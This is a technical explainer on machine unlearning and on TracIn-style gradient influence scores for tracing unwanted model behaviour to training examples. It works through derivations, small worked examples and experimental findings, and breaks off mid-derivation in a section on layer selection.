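# Using TracIn-style influence estimates to find the training examples behind a behaviour to be unlearned

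## Machine unlearning and the search for the data behind a behaviour

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and the first motive was privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand the deletion of their personal data. However, *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) points out that deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it. Researchers have since extended the idea to copyrighted books, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data.

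Most unlearning methods start from a list of the data to remove, but many requests start with an output that somebody objects to, so the data behind it must first be found. Influence scores can help with this search by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output. One of the simplest is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived from the update rule for gradient descent in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*.

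### How a model learns

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Let $w$ be this list and $z$ be one training example, such as a labelled photograph or a passage of text. The loss $\ell(w, z)$ measures how badly the model with weights $w$ does on $z$. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the passage, so a higher probability means a lower loss.

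The gradient $\nabla\ell(w, z)$ is a list as long as $w$. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises, and together the entries give the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. At each step it picks one training example $z$ and updates the weights by the rule

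$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla\ell(w, z).$$

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old weights. The learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Long after training has ended, they can use a handful of these checkpoints to estimate what effect a training example had at different stages.

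To illustrate the procedure, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which starts at 1, and its loss on some example is $(w-3)^2$. The loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56.

### The forget set and the retrained reference

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, whose effect on the model should be removed, and a retain set, whose effect should stay. Unlearning is judged against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training that model is a perfect way to unlearn, but the time and expense involved have led researchers to look for other methods. Mercuri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a modern deep model could take weeks and millions of dollars to train. Exact unlearning methods organise the original training so that a later deletion requires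 repeating only part of it. Approximate methods, which dominate for large models, adjust the finished weights and accept some difference from the reference.

Measuring that distance means comparing the distribution of models that unlearning may produce with the distribution that retraining may produce, because two training runs on the same data with different random seeds end in different weights. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common definition that uses two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set may be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus $\delta$, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. When both tolerances are zero, the two distributions are identical.

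A model retrained without the forget set, which is the reference for unlearning, usually still gets many of the forgotten examples right. Unlearning should therefore remove only the advantage that the model gained by training on those examples. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), a classifier got 100% of the examples in a forget set right before unlearning, when the set made up 1% of the training data. Models retrained without those examples still got 75.18% of them right, close to their 75.33% accuracy on test data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) proves that these two accuracies are likely to be close when the forget set $F$ is a large random sample. The probability that they differ by $g$ or more is at most $2e^{-2|F|g^2}$, where $|F|$ is the number of examples in $F$. For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, this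 bound is about 1.3%.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest unlearning method changes one sign. Instead of subtracting the gradient of a forget-set example, it adds it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \nabla\ell(w, z), \qquad z \in F.$$

The short pseudocode in *UNO* (2025) draws a batch from the forget set, averages its gradients, adds the result to the weights, and repeats these steps a fixed number of times. Many versions also take ordinary descent steps on the retain set to protect the rest of the model.

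Ascent does not exactly reverse training. In the one-weight model, training had moved the weight from 1 to 1.4. The gradient at 1.4 is −3.2, so an ascent step with the same learning rate moves the weight to 1.08, short of the starting point. A second step moves it to about 0.70, well past the starting point, because the procedure has no rule for stopping at 1.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found the same trouble in real networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models, which served as the reference. Most settings of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or wrecked it. Some runs on ten random examples came near the reference, but only with a learning rate and stopping time that nobody could have chosen without it. They argue that the underlying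 cause is the similarity between the forget set and the retain set, which means that raising the loss on one raises it on the other. The results in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* are consistent with this explanation. Gradient ascent, called NegGrad in that paper, left accuracy on the forget set at 96.37%, far above the reference, and still lowered test accuracy by about three points.

Gradient ascent does work in some simple settings. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size brings linear models and certain two-layer networks close to the retrained solution. But the proof depends on a carefully chosen step size, which the CIFAR-10 experiments lacked.

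### What "forget behaviour" means

A query is an output, or a set of outputs, whose causes in the training data someone wants to find. The forget behaviour is what the model does, before or after unlearning, on the queries that an unlearning request is meant to change. The forget set is a collection of training data. One can measure the forget behaviour from the model's outputs without having seen any of the training data.

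In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, for example, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study requests that a language model stop reproducing a song or a book word for word. They slide a window along the text, give the model 100 characters, and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. They count a passage as extractable if that probability is at least 0.001. Here the queries are the true continuations, and the forget behaviour is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to them. Questions about what happens in the song are not among the queries, and the model's answers to them should not change.

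The result of an unlearning test can depend on the choice of queries. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the test uses only the problems in that data, the model passes if it refuses to answer them, even if it still uses the skill it learned from the data to solve other hard problems.

Unlike unlearning, which is deliberate, catastrophic forgetting is the unintended loss of old skills while a model trains on something new. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes how further training on the retain set alone lets performance on the forget set decay, so a developer can use catastrophic forgetting as a slow and indirect way to unlearn. In *Machine Unlearning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) use the term "catastrophic unlearning" for cases where unlearning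 itself sharply reduces a model's general usefulness compared with the retrained reference.

A behaviour targeted for unlearning can survive even the perfect removal of a forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. The remaining training data contains many circles but few stars, so a model retrained without the forget set still recognises the two circles and fails only on the star. This fully achieves the aim of deleting three records but does almost nothing to stop the model from recognising circles. For that aim, the right reference would be a model that never trained on any circle.

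Triantafillou and colleagues would call the deletion of particular records "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole behaviour or concept. Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the reverse. They would use "unlearning" only for the removal of a precisely specified forget set, and terms such as "suppression" or "editing" for projects that start from a policy about what a model may say. More importantly, both groups insist that a claim of unlearning needs a stated reference model. For a behaviour, defining that model requires knowing which data to leave out of its training.

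### Why the forget set is often unknown

People who request unlearning rarely have access to the training data. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, give the example of an artist who wants a model to forget their style. The artist can supply pictures but cannot know which of them, or which copies, the developer used. The developer then has an unwanted output and a massive corpus but no list of which training examples led to the output, a situation that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*.

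D'Angelo and colleagues formalise this gap as the problem of finding a subset of the training data whose removal, followed by retraining, would change the model's predictions on an unwanted set of inputs while preserving them on a wanted set. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case. Trying every subset is infeasible because $n$ training examples have $2^n$ subsets, and testing each one requires training a model.

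Searching for copies of the offending text doesn't establish which training examples caused the behaviour either. Jha and colleagues searched for the words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in one corpus used for training language models. Exact matches of five words in a row covered 94.2% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics appeared well beyond lyrics pages, in places such as a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Matching text can even predate the work. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Jha and colleagues note that such overlap does not prove that any given document caused the model to reproduce the words. It shows where causes might be, but misses paraphrases and translations.

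Even when a request names its data, such as everything a particular contributor wrote, the data can be hard to find because processing has usually cut the link between each record and its author before the text reaches the model. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) proposes logging each training record's sources and authors when the pipeline writes it to disk, so that a simple lookup returns the right records. For such requests, this is better than any statistical guess. However, it works only if the developer kept these logs from the start, and authorship records can't show which passages produced a behaviour.

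Corrupted data are even harder to identify, because nobody reports them. Goel (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, argues that developers can realistically flag only a small part of the manipulated examples in a large dataset, and finds that most unlearning methods fail unless they receive most of them. Retraining from scratch also fails. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that the unflagged examples stay in the retain set, so the model retrained without the flagged ones is no longer a gold standard. *Confess What You Know* (2026) traces unlearning failures to forget sets that don't match what the model has memorised, either because they leave out memorised material or because they include facts that the model never learned.

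### Three questions for influence scores

TracIn scores a training example's contribution to a behaviour by estimating how much each training step that used the example lowered the loss on the query, then adding up these estimates. The examples with the highest totals are candidates for the forget set, but a high total does not guarantee that the behaviour would disappear without the example. If the corpus holds fifty copies of a verse, for instance, each copy may have contributed, yet deleting one may change nothing.

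An unlearning run is a sequence of weight updates meant to remove the forget set's effect. If those updates are gradient steps, TracIn-style scores can also be used to estimate which of them changed the behaviour. An ascent step on a training example pushes the query's loss in the opposite direction from a training step on that example, at least while the steps are small. The scores could show whether a few examples caused most of the change, or whether descent steps on the retain set were restoring what the ascent steps had removed.

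The hardest question is what remains in the model after unlearning. A model may stop producing an output while the information behind it stays in the weights, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns against treating suppression of outputs as removal. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by altering activity in the models' intermediate layers to try to restore the unlearned class. They could restore it at a high rate for most of the methods. Language models show a similar weakness. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, report an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that unlearning had seemed to remove. An influence score computed on the unlearned model might reveal such remaining information,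 but only comparing the model with one retrained without the forget set can show how much of it is due to that set.

None of these uses changes the model's weights. Shankar and colleagues also review a family of unlearning methods that use influence formulas to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, then apply that difference to the model. An error in this estimate changes the model directly, while an error in a diagnostic score leads an engineer to the wrong training examples.

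## The TracIn score and how it is derived

The loss on a query rises and falls during training, and TracIn divides these changes among the training examples that produced them. Garima and colleagues start from an ideal score that is exact but impractical, then approximate it with versions that take less compute. Each approximation introduces an error, and the size of these errors determines how far an engineer can trust a list of high-scoring examples.

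### The ideal score and the additivity lemma

Suppose that each training step uses a single example. Let $w_t$ be the weights before step $t$, $z_t$ the example used in that step, and $q$ the query. The step lowers the query's loss by $\ell(w_t, q) - \ell(w_{t+1}, q)$, which is negative if the loss rises. The ideal score of a training example $z$ is the sum of these drops over all the steps that used it:

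$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, q) - \ell(w_{t+1}, q)\big].$$

An example's score is a sum with one term for each training step that used the example, so an example that was never used has a score of zero. If the query is a set of outputs, one can score each output separately and add the results.

Garima and colleagues prove a lemma about these scores. Over a run of $T$ steps, the scores of all $n$ training examples add up to the total drop in the query's loss:

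$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, q) = \ell(w_0, q) - \ell(w_T, q).$$

The proof follows from adding up the scores. Each step used exactly one example, so the sum counts every step's drop in loss once. The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so it appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. These terms cancel, leaving the first loss minus the last.

Because of the lemma, we can read a score as a share of the total drop in loss. If training lowered the loss on an unwanted passage by 5 and one document has a score of 1, the steps on that document account for a fifth of the drop. Some scores are negative, so the positive ones can add up to more than the total. A score measures the effect of those steps in one training run and doesn't estimate what the loss would have been without the document.

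Part of any query's drop in loss also comes from general learning. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) computed a close relative of TracIn while training GPT-2, with a mathematical text as the query. Scientific papers received a far larger share of the total score than their share of the training data. General web pages had positive scores in the first few iterations, then negative, then near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the web pages helped at first because the model was still learning grammar and common knowledge. By the same reasoning, a document can have a positive score for an unwanted passage only because the model learned some English from it.

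### Proponents and opponents

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi et al., 2020) calls a training example with a positive score a proponent of the query and one with a negative score an opponent. In one of its examples, the query to an image classifier is a photograph of a zucchini in a seatbelt, with the correct label "zucchini". Other pictures of zucchinis are proponents, since training on them lowers the loss on the query, and pictures labelled "seatbelt" are opponents. A picture labelled "sunglasses" that also shows a seatbelt is a proponent, because it teaches the model that a picture with a seatbelt can have another label.

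Opponents can show what a model confuses. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia articles into 14 categories. Their query was the article on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, whose category is "office holder". The three strongest opponents were all articles in the category "artist", about a Polish poet who was also a politician, a boy-band singer who was also a politician, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. They had to filter out the training examples that the model misclassified to get such a clear list, because those examples have large gradients and so appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries.

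The terms "proponent" and "opponent" do not imply that an example is good or bad. As Hammoudeh and Lowd point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the label in a query need not be correct. In unlearning, the query is usually an unwanted output, so the proponents are the examples that made that output more likely.

### The first-order approximation

Computing the ideal score requires measuring the query's loss before and after every training step. If the query comes from an unlearning request made after training, this requires a saved copy of the weights from every step.

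TracIn itself replaces the exact drop with an estimate from gradients. When the weights move a short distance, the loss changes by approximately the gradient times the movement:

$$\ell(w_{t+1}, q) \approx \ell(w_t, q) + \nabla\ell(w_t, q) \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t).$$

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. In stochastic gradient descent, the movement is $-\eta_t \nabla\ell(w_t, z_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

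$$\ell(w_t, q) - \ell(w_{t+1}, q) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, q) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z_t).$$

Adding up these estimates over the steps that used $z$ gives the score that Garima and colleagues call TracIn:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, q) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z).$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the query. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles, as when the two examples depend on entirely different weights.

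The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, which introduces an error in each step roughly proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts that error to about a quarter.

### A worked example

A model with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its prediction for an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{prediction} - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is $(\text{prediction} - y)$ times $x$. The weights start at $(0, 0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The query has $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 2$, so the model's starting prediction for it is 0, with a loss of 2.

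Step one uses example A, with $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = 1$. Its gradient is $(-1, 0)$ and the query's gradient is $(-2, -2)$. Their dot product is 2, so the predicted drop in the query's loss is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The step moves the weights to $(0.1, 0)$, so the model now predicts 0.1 for the query. The query's loss is then $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.9^2 = 1.805$, so the true drop is 0.195.

Step two uses example C, with $x = (0, 1)$ and $y = -1$. Its gradient is $(0, 1)$, and the query's gradient is now $(-1.9, -1.9)$. The dot product is −1.9, and the predicted drop is −0.19. The weights move to $(0.1, -0.1)$, which returns the query's prediction to 0 and its loss to 2, so the true drop is −0.195.

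| | Step one (A) | Step two (C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | |
| Gradient of the training example | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | |
| Gradient of the query | (−2, −2) | (−1.9, −1.9) | |
| Predicted drop in query loss | 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| True drop in query loss | 0.195 | −0.195 | 0 |

A is a proponent and C is an opponent. By the lemma, the true drops sum to zero, because the query's loss was 2 both before and after training. An engineer who looked only at those two losses would conclude that the model had learned nothing relevant to the query, when two effects had actually cancelled out.

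The predicted drops sum to 0.01 because the lemma holds exactly only for the ideal score. In this model the query's loss curves upward, so a straight-line estimate always predicts too low a loss. It overstates the drop in step one by 0.005 and understates the rise in step two by the same amount, so the errors add up to 0.01. In a neural network the loss can curve either way, so some of the errors may cancel.

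Scores also depend on the order of the training examples. If C had come before A, A's score would have been 0.21 instead of 0.2, and C's would have been −0.2 instead of −0.19. These differences can be much larger in a long run on a real network, where the gradients change a lot from start to finish.

### Splitting a step across a minibatch

The ideal score does not extend to training steps that average the gradients of a small batch of examples (a minibatch). One can still measure the drop in the query's loss, but Garima and colleagues see no obvious way to divide it among the examples in the batch. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that dividing it equally would not separate the examples that helped from those that did harm.

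Suppose A and C form a single batch in the two-weight model. Their average gradient is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and the step moves the weights from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.05, -0.05)$. The prediction for the query stays at 0 and its loss stays at 2, so splitting the change in loss equally between A and C would give both examples a score of zero.

The first-order approximation solves the problem, because the estimated drop for a batch is already a sum with one term per example. For a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples,

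$$\ell(w_t, q) - \ell(w_{t+1}, q) \approx \sum_{z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, q).$$

Each example in a batch has its own term. In the batch of A and C, A's term is 0.1 and C's is −0.1. An example's TracIn score is the sum of its terms over all the batches that contained it.

This division can be justified with game theory. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a team's winnings, averages how much a player adds to every possible group of the other players. Wang and colleagues apply it to a batch, treating the examples as players and the change in the query's loss as the winnings. To first order, an example adds the same amount whichever other examples are present, so its Shapley value is its gradient term, which is also its TracIn share.

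However, this score fairly divides an estimate of the drop in loss, not the actual drop. Wang and colleagues also derive a more accurate, second-order version, which adds a term that uses the curvature of the query's loss to measure how examples in a batch interact. If a batch contains several near-copies of an example, this term reduces the score of each. When they trained GPT-2, the first-order estimate of a step's effect was generally within 10% of the true value, and the second-order estimate was within 4%.

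### TracInCP

TracIn still needs the weights from every step and a record of which examples each batch contained. Developers rarely have both, but they usually have some checkpoints. Garima and colleagues therefore propose a version called TracInCP. Let $w_{t_1}, \ldots, w_{t_k}$ be $k$ checkpoints. The derivation makes two assumptions about the training between one checkpoint and the next: it visits each example exactly once, and the learning rate stays constant. The weights at the moment of each visit are unknown, so TracInCP uses the first checkpoint after the visit in their place:

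$$\text{TracInCP}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(w_{t_i}, q) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_{t_i}, z).$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch of training that ends at checkpoint $i$.

In the two-weight model, the run visited A and C once each, so a single checkpoint at the end, with weights $(0.1, -0.1)$, satisfies both assumptions. At that checkpoint, the gradient is $(-0.9, 0)$ for A, $(0, 0.9)$ for C, and $(-2, -2)$ for the query. The TracInCP scores are 0.18 and −0.18, close to the TracIn scores of 0.2 and −0.19. They are slightly smaller in magnitude because the model had already learned something from A and C by then.

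A developer can meet the assumption about visits by saving a checkpoint after each full pass through the data. Garima and colleagues departed from it in their own experiments by using only every thirtieth such checkpoint, so training visited each example 30 times between the checkpoints they used. They argue that the assumption is needed only for an approximate version of the additivity lemma and that the score is useful without it. When the assumption fails, the scores can still rank training examples against each other, but a developer can no longer read them as shares of the total drop in loss.

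One clear advantage of TracInCP over TracIn is that it gives two identical copies of a training passage the same score, because it evaluates both at the same checkpoints. The copies usually fall into different batches at different times during training, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their TracIn scores can then differ by several orders of magnitude. Equal scores are more useful for assembling a forget set, since there is rarely a reason to remove one copy and keep the other. Garima and colleagues call TracInCP an improvement on the ideal score in one sense, because it ignores the order in which a particular run happened to visit the data.

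The disadvantage is that the scores depend on which checkpoints are chosen. Wang and colleagues warn that TracInCP may deviate significantly from the step-by-step score for this reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, also lists the use of a few selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy. An example that mattered only briefly during training can receive a low score if no checkpoint comes from that period.

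### Scores for examples outside the training data

The TracInCP formula depends on the example $z$ only through its gradient at each checkpoint, which one can compute whether or not training ever used $z$. Garima and colleagues therefore interpret the score counterfactually, as an estimate of how much the query's loss would have dropped if training had visited $z$ at each of those checkpoints.

Suppose an example with $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$ played no part in training the two-weight model. At the final checkpoint its gradient is $(-1, -1)$ and the dot product with the query's gradient is 4, which gives a TracInCP score of 0.4. This is more than twice the score of A, which the model did train on. The score is a good forecast of the effect of training on the example next, since a real step on it from this checkpoint would lower the query's loss by 0.38. But it is false as a measure of past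 influence, because the model never took a step on the example and its ideal score is therefore zero.

The counterfactual reading is often more natural for language models, because many of them train on most of their text only once. With ten checkpoints, TracInCP adds up ten terms for a document that the model processed once in training, and some of those terms come from checkpoints saved before that happened.

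Someone who wants a model to forget their work can supply a text, and the developer can score it without knowing whether the training data contained that exact version. But a high score does not show that the model trained on the text. The developer needs a record of the training data to establish that. A text that was never in the training data cannot be part of a forget set, however high its score.

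### Adam and other optimisers

The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers train almost all modern language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, $m_t$, is of recent gradients, and the other, $v_t$, is of their squares. The update rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + c},$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This changes the derivation in two ways. Because $m_t$ contains gradients from earlier batches, each example continues to move the weights after its own step is over. And because the rule divides by $\sqrt{v_t}$, weights with consistently large gradients move less than they would in plain gradient descent, so the ordinary dot product gives them too much importance.

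Garima and colleagues wrote that the first-order formula should change to suit the optimiser, but they expected the practical form of TracInCP to stay the same. Wang and colleagues used the plain formula in place of one adapted to Adam and reported that it worked well in their experiments.

More recent results are less encouraging. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, trained the same model on the same data with each optimiser and estimated the value of every training example by repeated retraining. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06, so an example's influence depends heavily on the optimiser. They also derived a first-order score for Adam, which replaces the training example's gradient with the direction of Adam's update. Its correlation with the measured effects was above 0.99. For the plain formula, they report correlations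 of about 0.74 in one comparison and about 0.11 in another.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a similar problem in SGD-influence, a method related to TracIn. SGD-influence estimates the effect of leaving an example out of one training step, including how later steps amplify or dampen that effect, whereas TracIn counts only the immediate drop. To check the estimates, Deng and colleagues left examples out of single steps and reran the rest of the training. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, SGD-influence's ranking of examples had a correlation of 0.48 with the true ranking at the lowest learning rate they tried. A version that follows AdamW's update rule reached 0.84.

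Their experiments also show how much step size matters. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, even the corrected version achieved a rank correlation of only 0.21 with a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.79 at 0.00001. These figures do not measure TracIn directly, but TracIn makes the same assumption about the optimiser and the same first-order approximation. Scores from applying the plain formula to a model trained with Adam are therefore best treated as a rough ranking.

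### Self-influence and the experiments of 2020

The self-influence of a training example is its TracIn score with itself as the query. The dot product of a gradient with itself is the square of its length, so with one example per step,

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \|\nabla\ell(w_t, z)\|^2.$$

An example's self-influence is never negative, and it is large when the example's gradient stays large throughout training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that if an example resembles many others, training on those others also lowers its loss, so training on the example itself lowers it little further. When an example is the only one of its kind, only training on that example can lower its loss, so its self-influence tends to be high. Mislabelled examples are usually of this second kind, since training on other pictures of cats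 does not lower the loss on a cat picture labelled "dog". So are correctly labelled but unusual examples. Liu and Pruthi show one with high self-influence, a picture labelled "oscilloscope" that contains only the wavy trace and no instrument.

In their main test, Garima and colleagues used self-influence to find mislabelled training examples. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then took 10% of the training examples and changed each label to the wrong class that the network scored highest. A second network, trained on the altered data, matched 99.6% of its training labels, including the altered ones, but its test accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 93.4% for training on the original labels. They then ranked all the training examples by self-influence, applying TracInCP to only the network's last layer. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the altered labels, compared with the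 20% expected from a random ranking.

The TracIn paper compared TracIn with two other methods. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, using the curvature of the loss to correct the gradient product. Representer points express a prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. For both methods, the top 20% of the ranking contained less than half of the altered labels.

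The choice of checkpoint affected which errors were found. After 30 passes through the data, the top-ranked examples included many mislabelled deer and frogs, whereas after 150 passes they included more trucks. Garima and colleagues think this is because the network learned different classes at different times. Weighting every checkpoint equally, instead of by its learning rate, made little difference.

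Garima and colleagues checked the first-order approximation directly on a smaller network, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. It had about 240,000 weights, few enough to compute the estimate at every training step. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each step with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that gradients can predict how one training step on a whole batch changes the loss on a query, at least in a small network. It does not test how the score divides that change among the examples in the batch. In a separate comparison on MNIST, the step-by-step score found mislabelled examples somewhat faster than TracInCP did.

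TracIn's success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that it can trace a behaviour to its causes. Self-influence compares each example only with itself, so a method can do well at this task by measuring little more than the length of each gradient. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a comparison on MNIST that illustrates this. Each method was scored on the chance that it ranks a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one. TracIn with ten checkpoints scored 99.7%. A method that compresses the gradients at random and ignores curvature scored 98.6%, slightly better than the 98.2% of a method designed to account for curvature.

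Mucsányi and colleagues argue that a score used to clean up a dataset need not predict the effect of removing an example and retraining, as long as it finds the errors. Unlearning does need that prediction, because its success is judged against a model retrained without the forget set. Finding a forget set means ranking many examples by their effect on one shared query, then checking whether the behaviour changes in a model trained without the top-ranked ones. The 2020 experiments did not include this check.

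## Approximations that make the score affordable on large models

TracInCP needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, with one entry per model weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, one gradient is 32 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced the outputs of a model of this size to its training data, the 365 million passages of a web corpus called C4. Storing full gradients for all the passages would have taken about 12 million terabytes per checkpoint. A developer could avoid the storage by recomputing the gradients for each new query, but each query would then require, at every checkpoint, about as much computation as a training pass over the whole corpus.

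In practice, developers combine several shortcuts. Some make the same calculation cheaper and less precise, while others change what the score measures.

### Using fewer checkpoints

The compute TracInCP needs is proportional to the number of checkpoints. Garima and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss falls steadily, with more where it falls faster. They would skip the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and the period after the model has converged, when the gradients are too small to add much. They warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy. In their MNIST experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step TracIn scores than the last checkpoint did.

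The loss of a language model shows why late gradients shrink. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or a piece of one) the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient of any token the model predicts with confidence to almost nothing. The factor falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A passage from which the model learned a fact can therefore have almost no gradient on that fact by the end of training.

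Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one test, each fact came from fifty documents, and the data also included irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries. The plain gradient dot product placed only 1% of the right documents in its top fifty results. Removing the factor $1-p$ raised this to 35%, and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document as well raised it to 100%. Adding checkpoints isn't enough by itself, since TracIn stayed below 35% throughout this task.

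Chang and colleagues suspect the same effect in some of their results, which used only the final checkpoint. When the query stated that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top result was a note about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. They suggest that the model learned such common facts early, so the passages that taught them produced little gradient at the final checkpoint.

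In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of using fewer checkpoints in a related task, choosing fine-tuning data to improve a given skill. They scored about 270,000 examples, trained a model on the top 5% and tested it on three benchmarks. The average result was 49.3 with four checkpoints, 47.8 with one and 46.0 with a random 5% of the data, so a single checkpoint kept a little over half of the gain over random selection. This is only indirect evidence about tracing, partly because, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), LESS tends to select examples with the same answer format as the query.

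Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that a score from the final checkpoint alone measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not how much the example contributed during training. To test this sensitivity directly, one can continue training the final model with and without the example and compare the results. Wei and colleagues found that gradient dot products sometimes predicted the difference well at first, but the predictions got worse as training continued.

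### Using some of the layers

Restricting the calculation to one layer shortens every gradient. Garima and colleagues used only the last layer of their CIFAR-10 classifier, where the dot product is especially cheap. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output $y$. For two examples, with the second marked by a dash, the dot product of the gradients splits into two small ones:

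$$\nabla_W \ell \cdot \nabla_W \ell' = (\nabla_y \ell \cdot \nabla_{y'} \ell')\,(x \cdot x').$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a poor choice for text. Their reason is what they call the cancellation effect. Suppose one example pushes a weight up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. The weight ends where it began, so it can't explain what the model learned, yet it adds a large term to both examples' scores. They measure the effect for a group of weights $W$ with the ratio

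$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_z \eta_i\, \|\nabla_W \ell(w_{t_i}, z)\|}{\sum_i \|W_{t_{i+1}} - W_{t_i}\|}.$$

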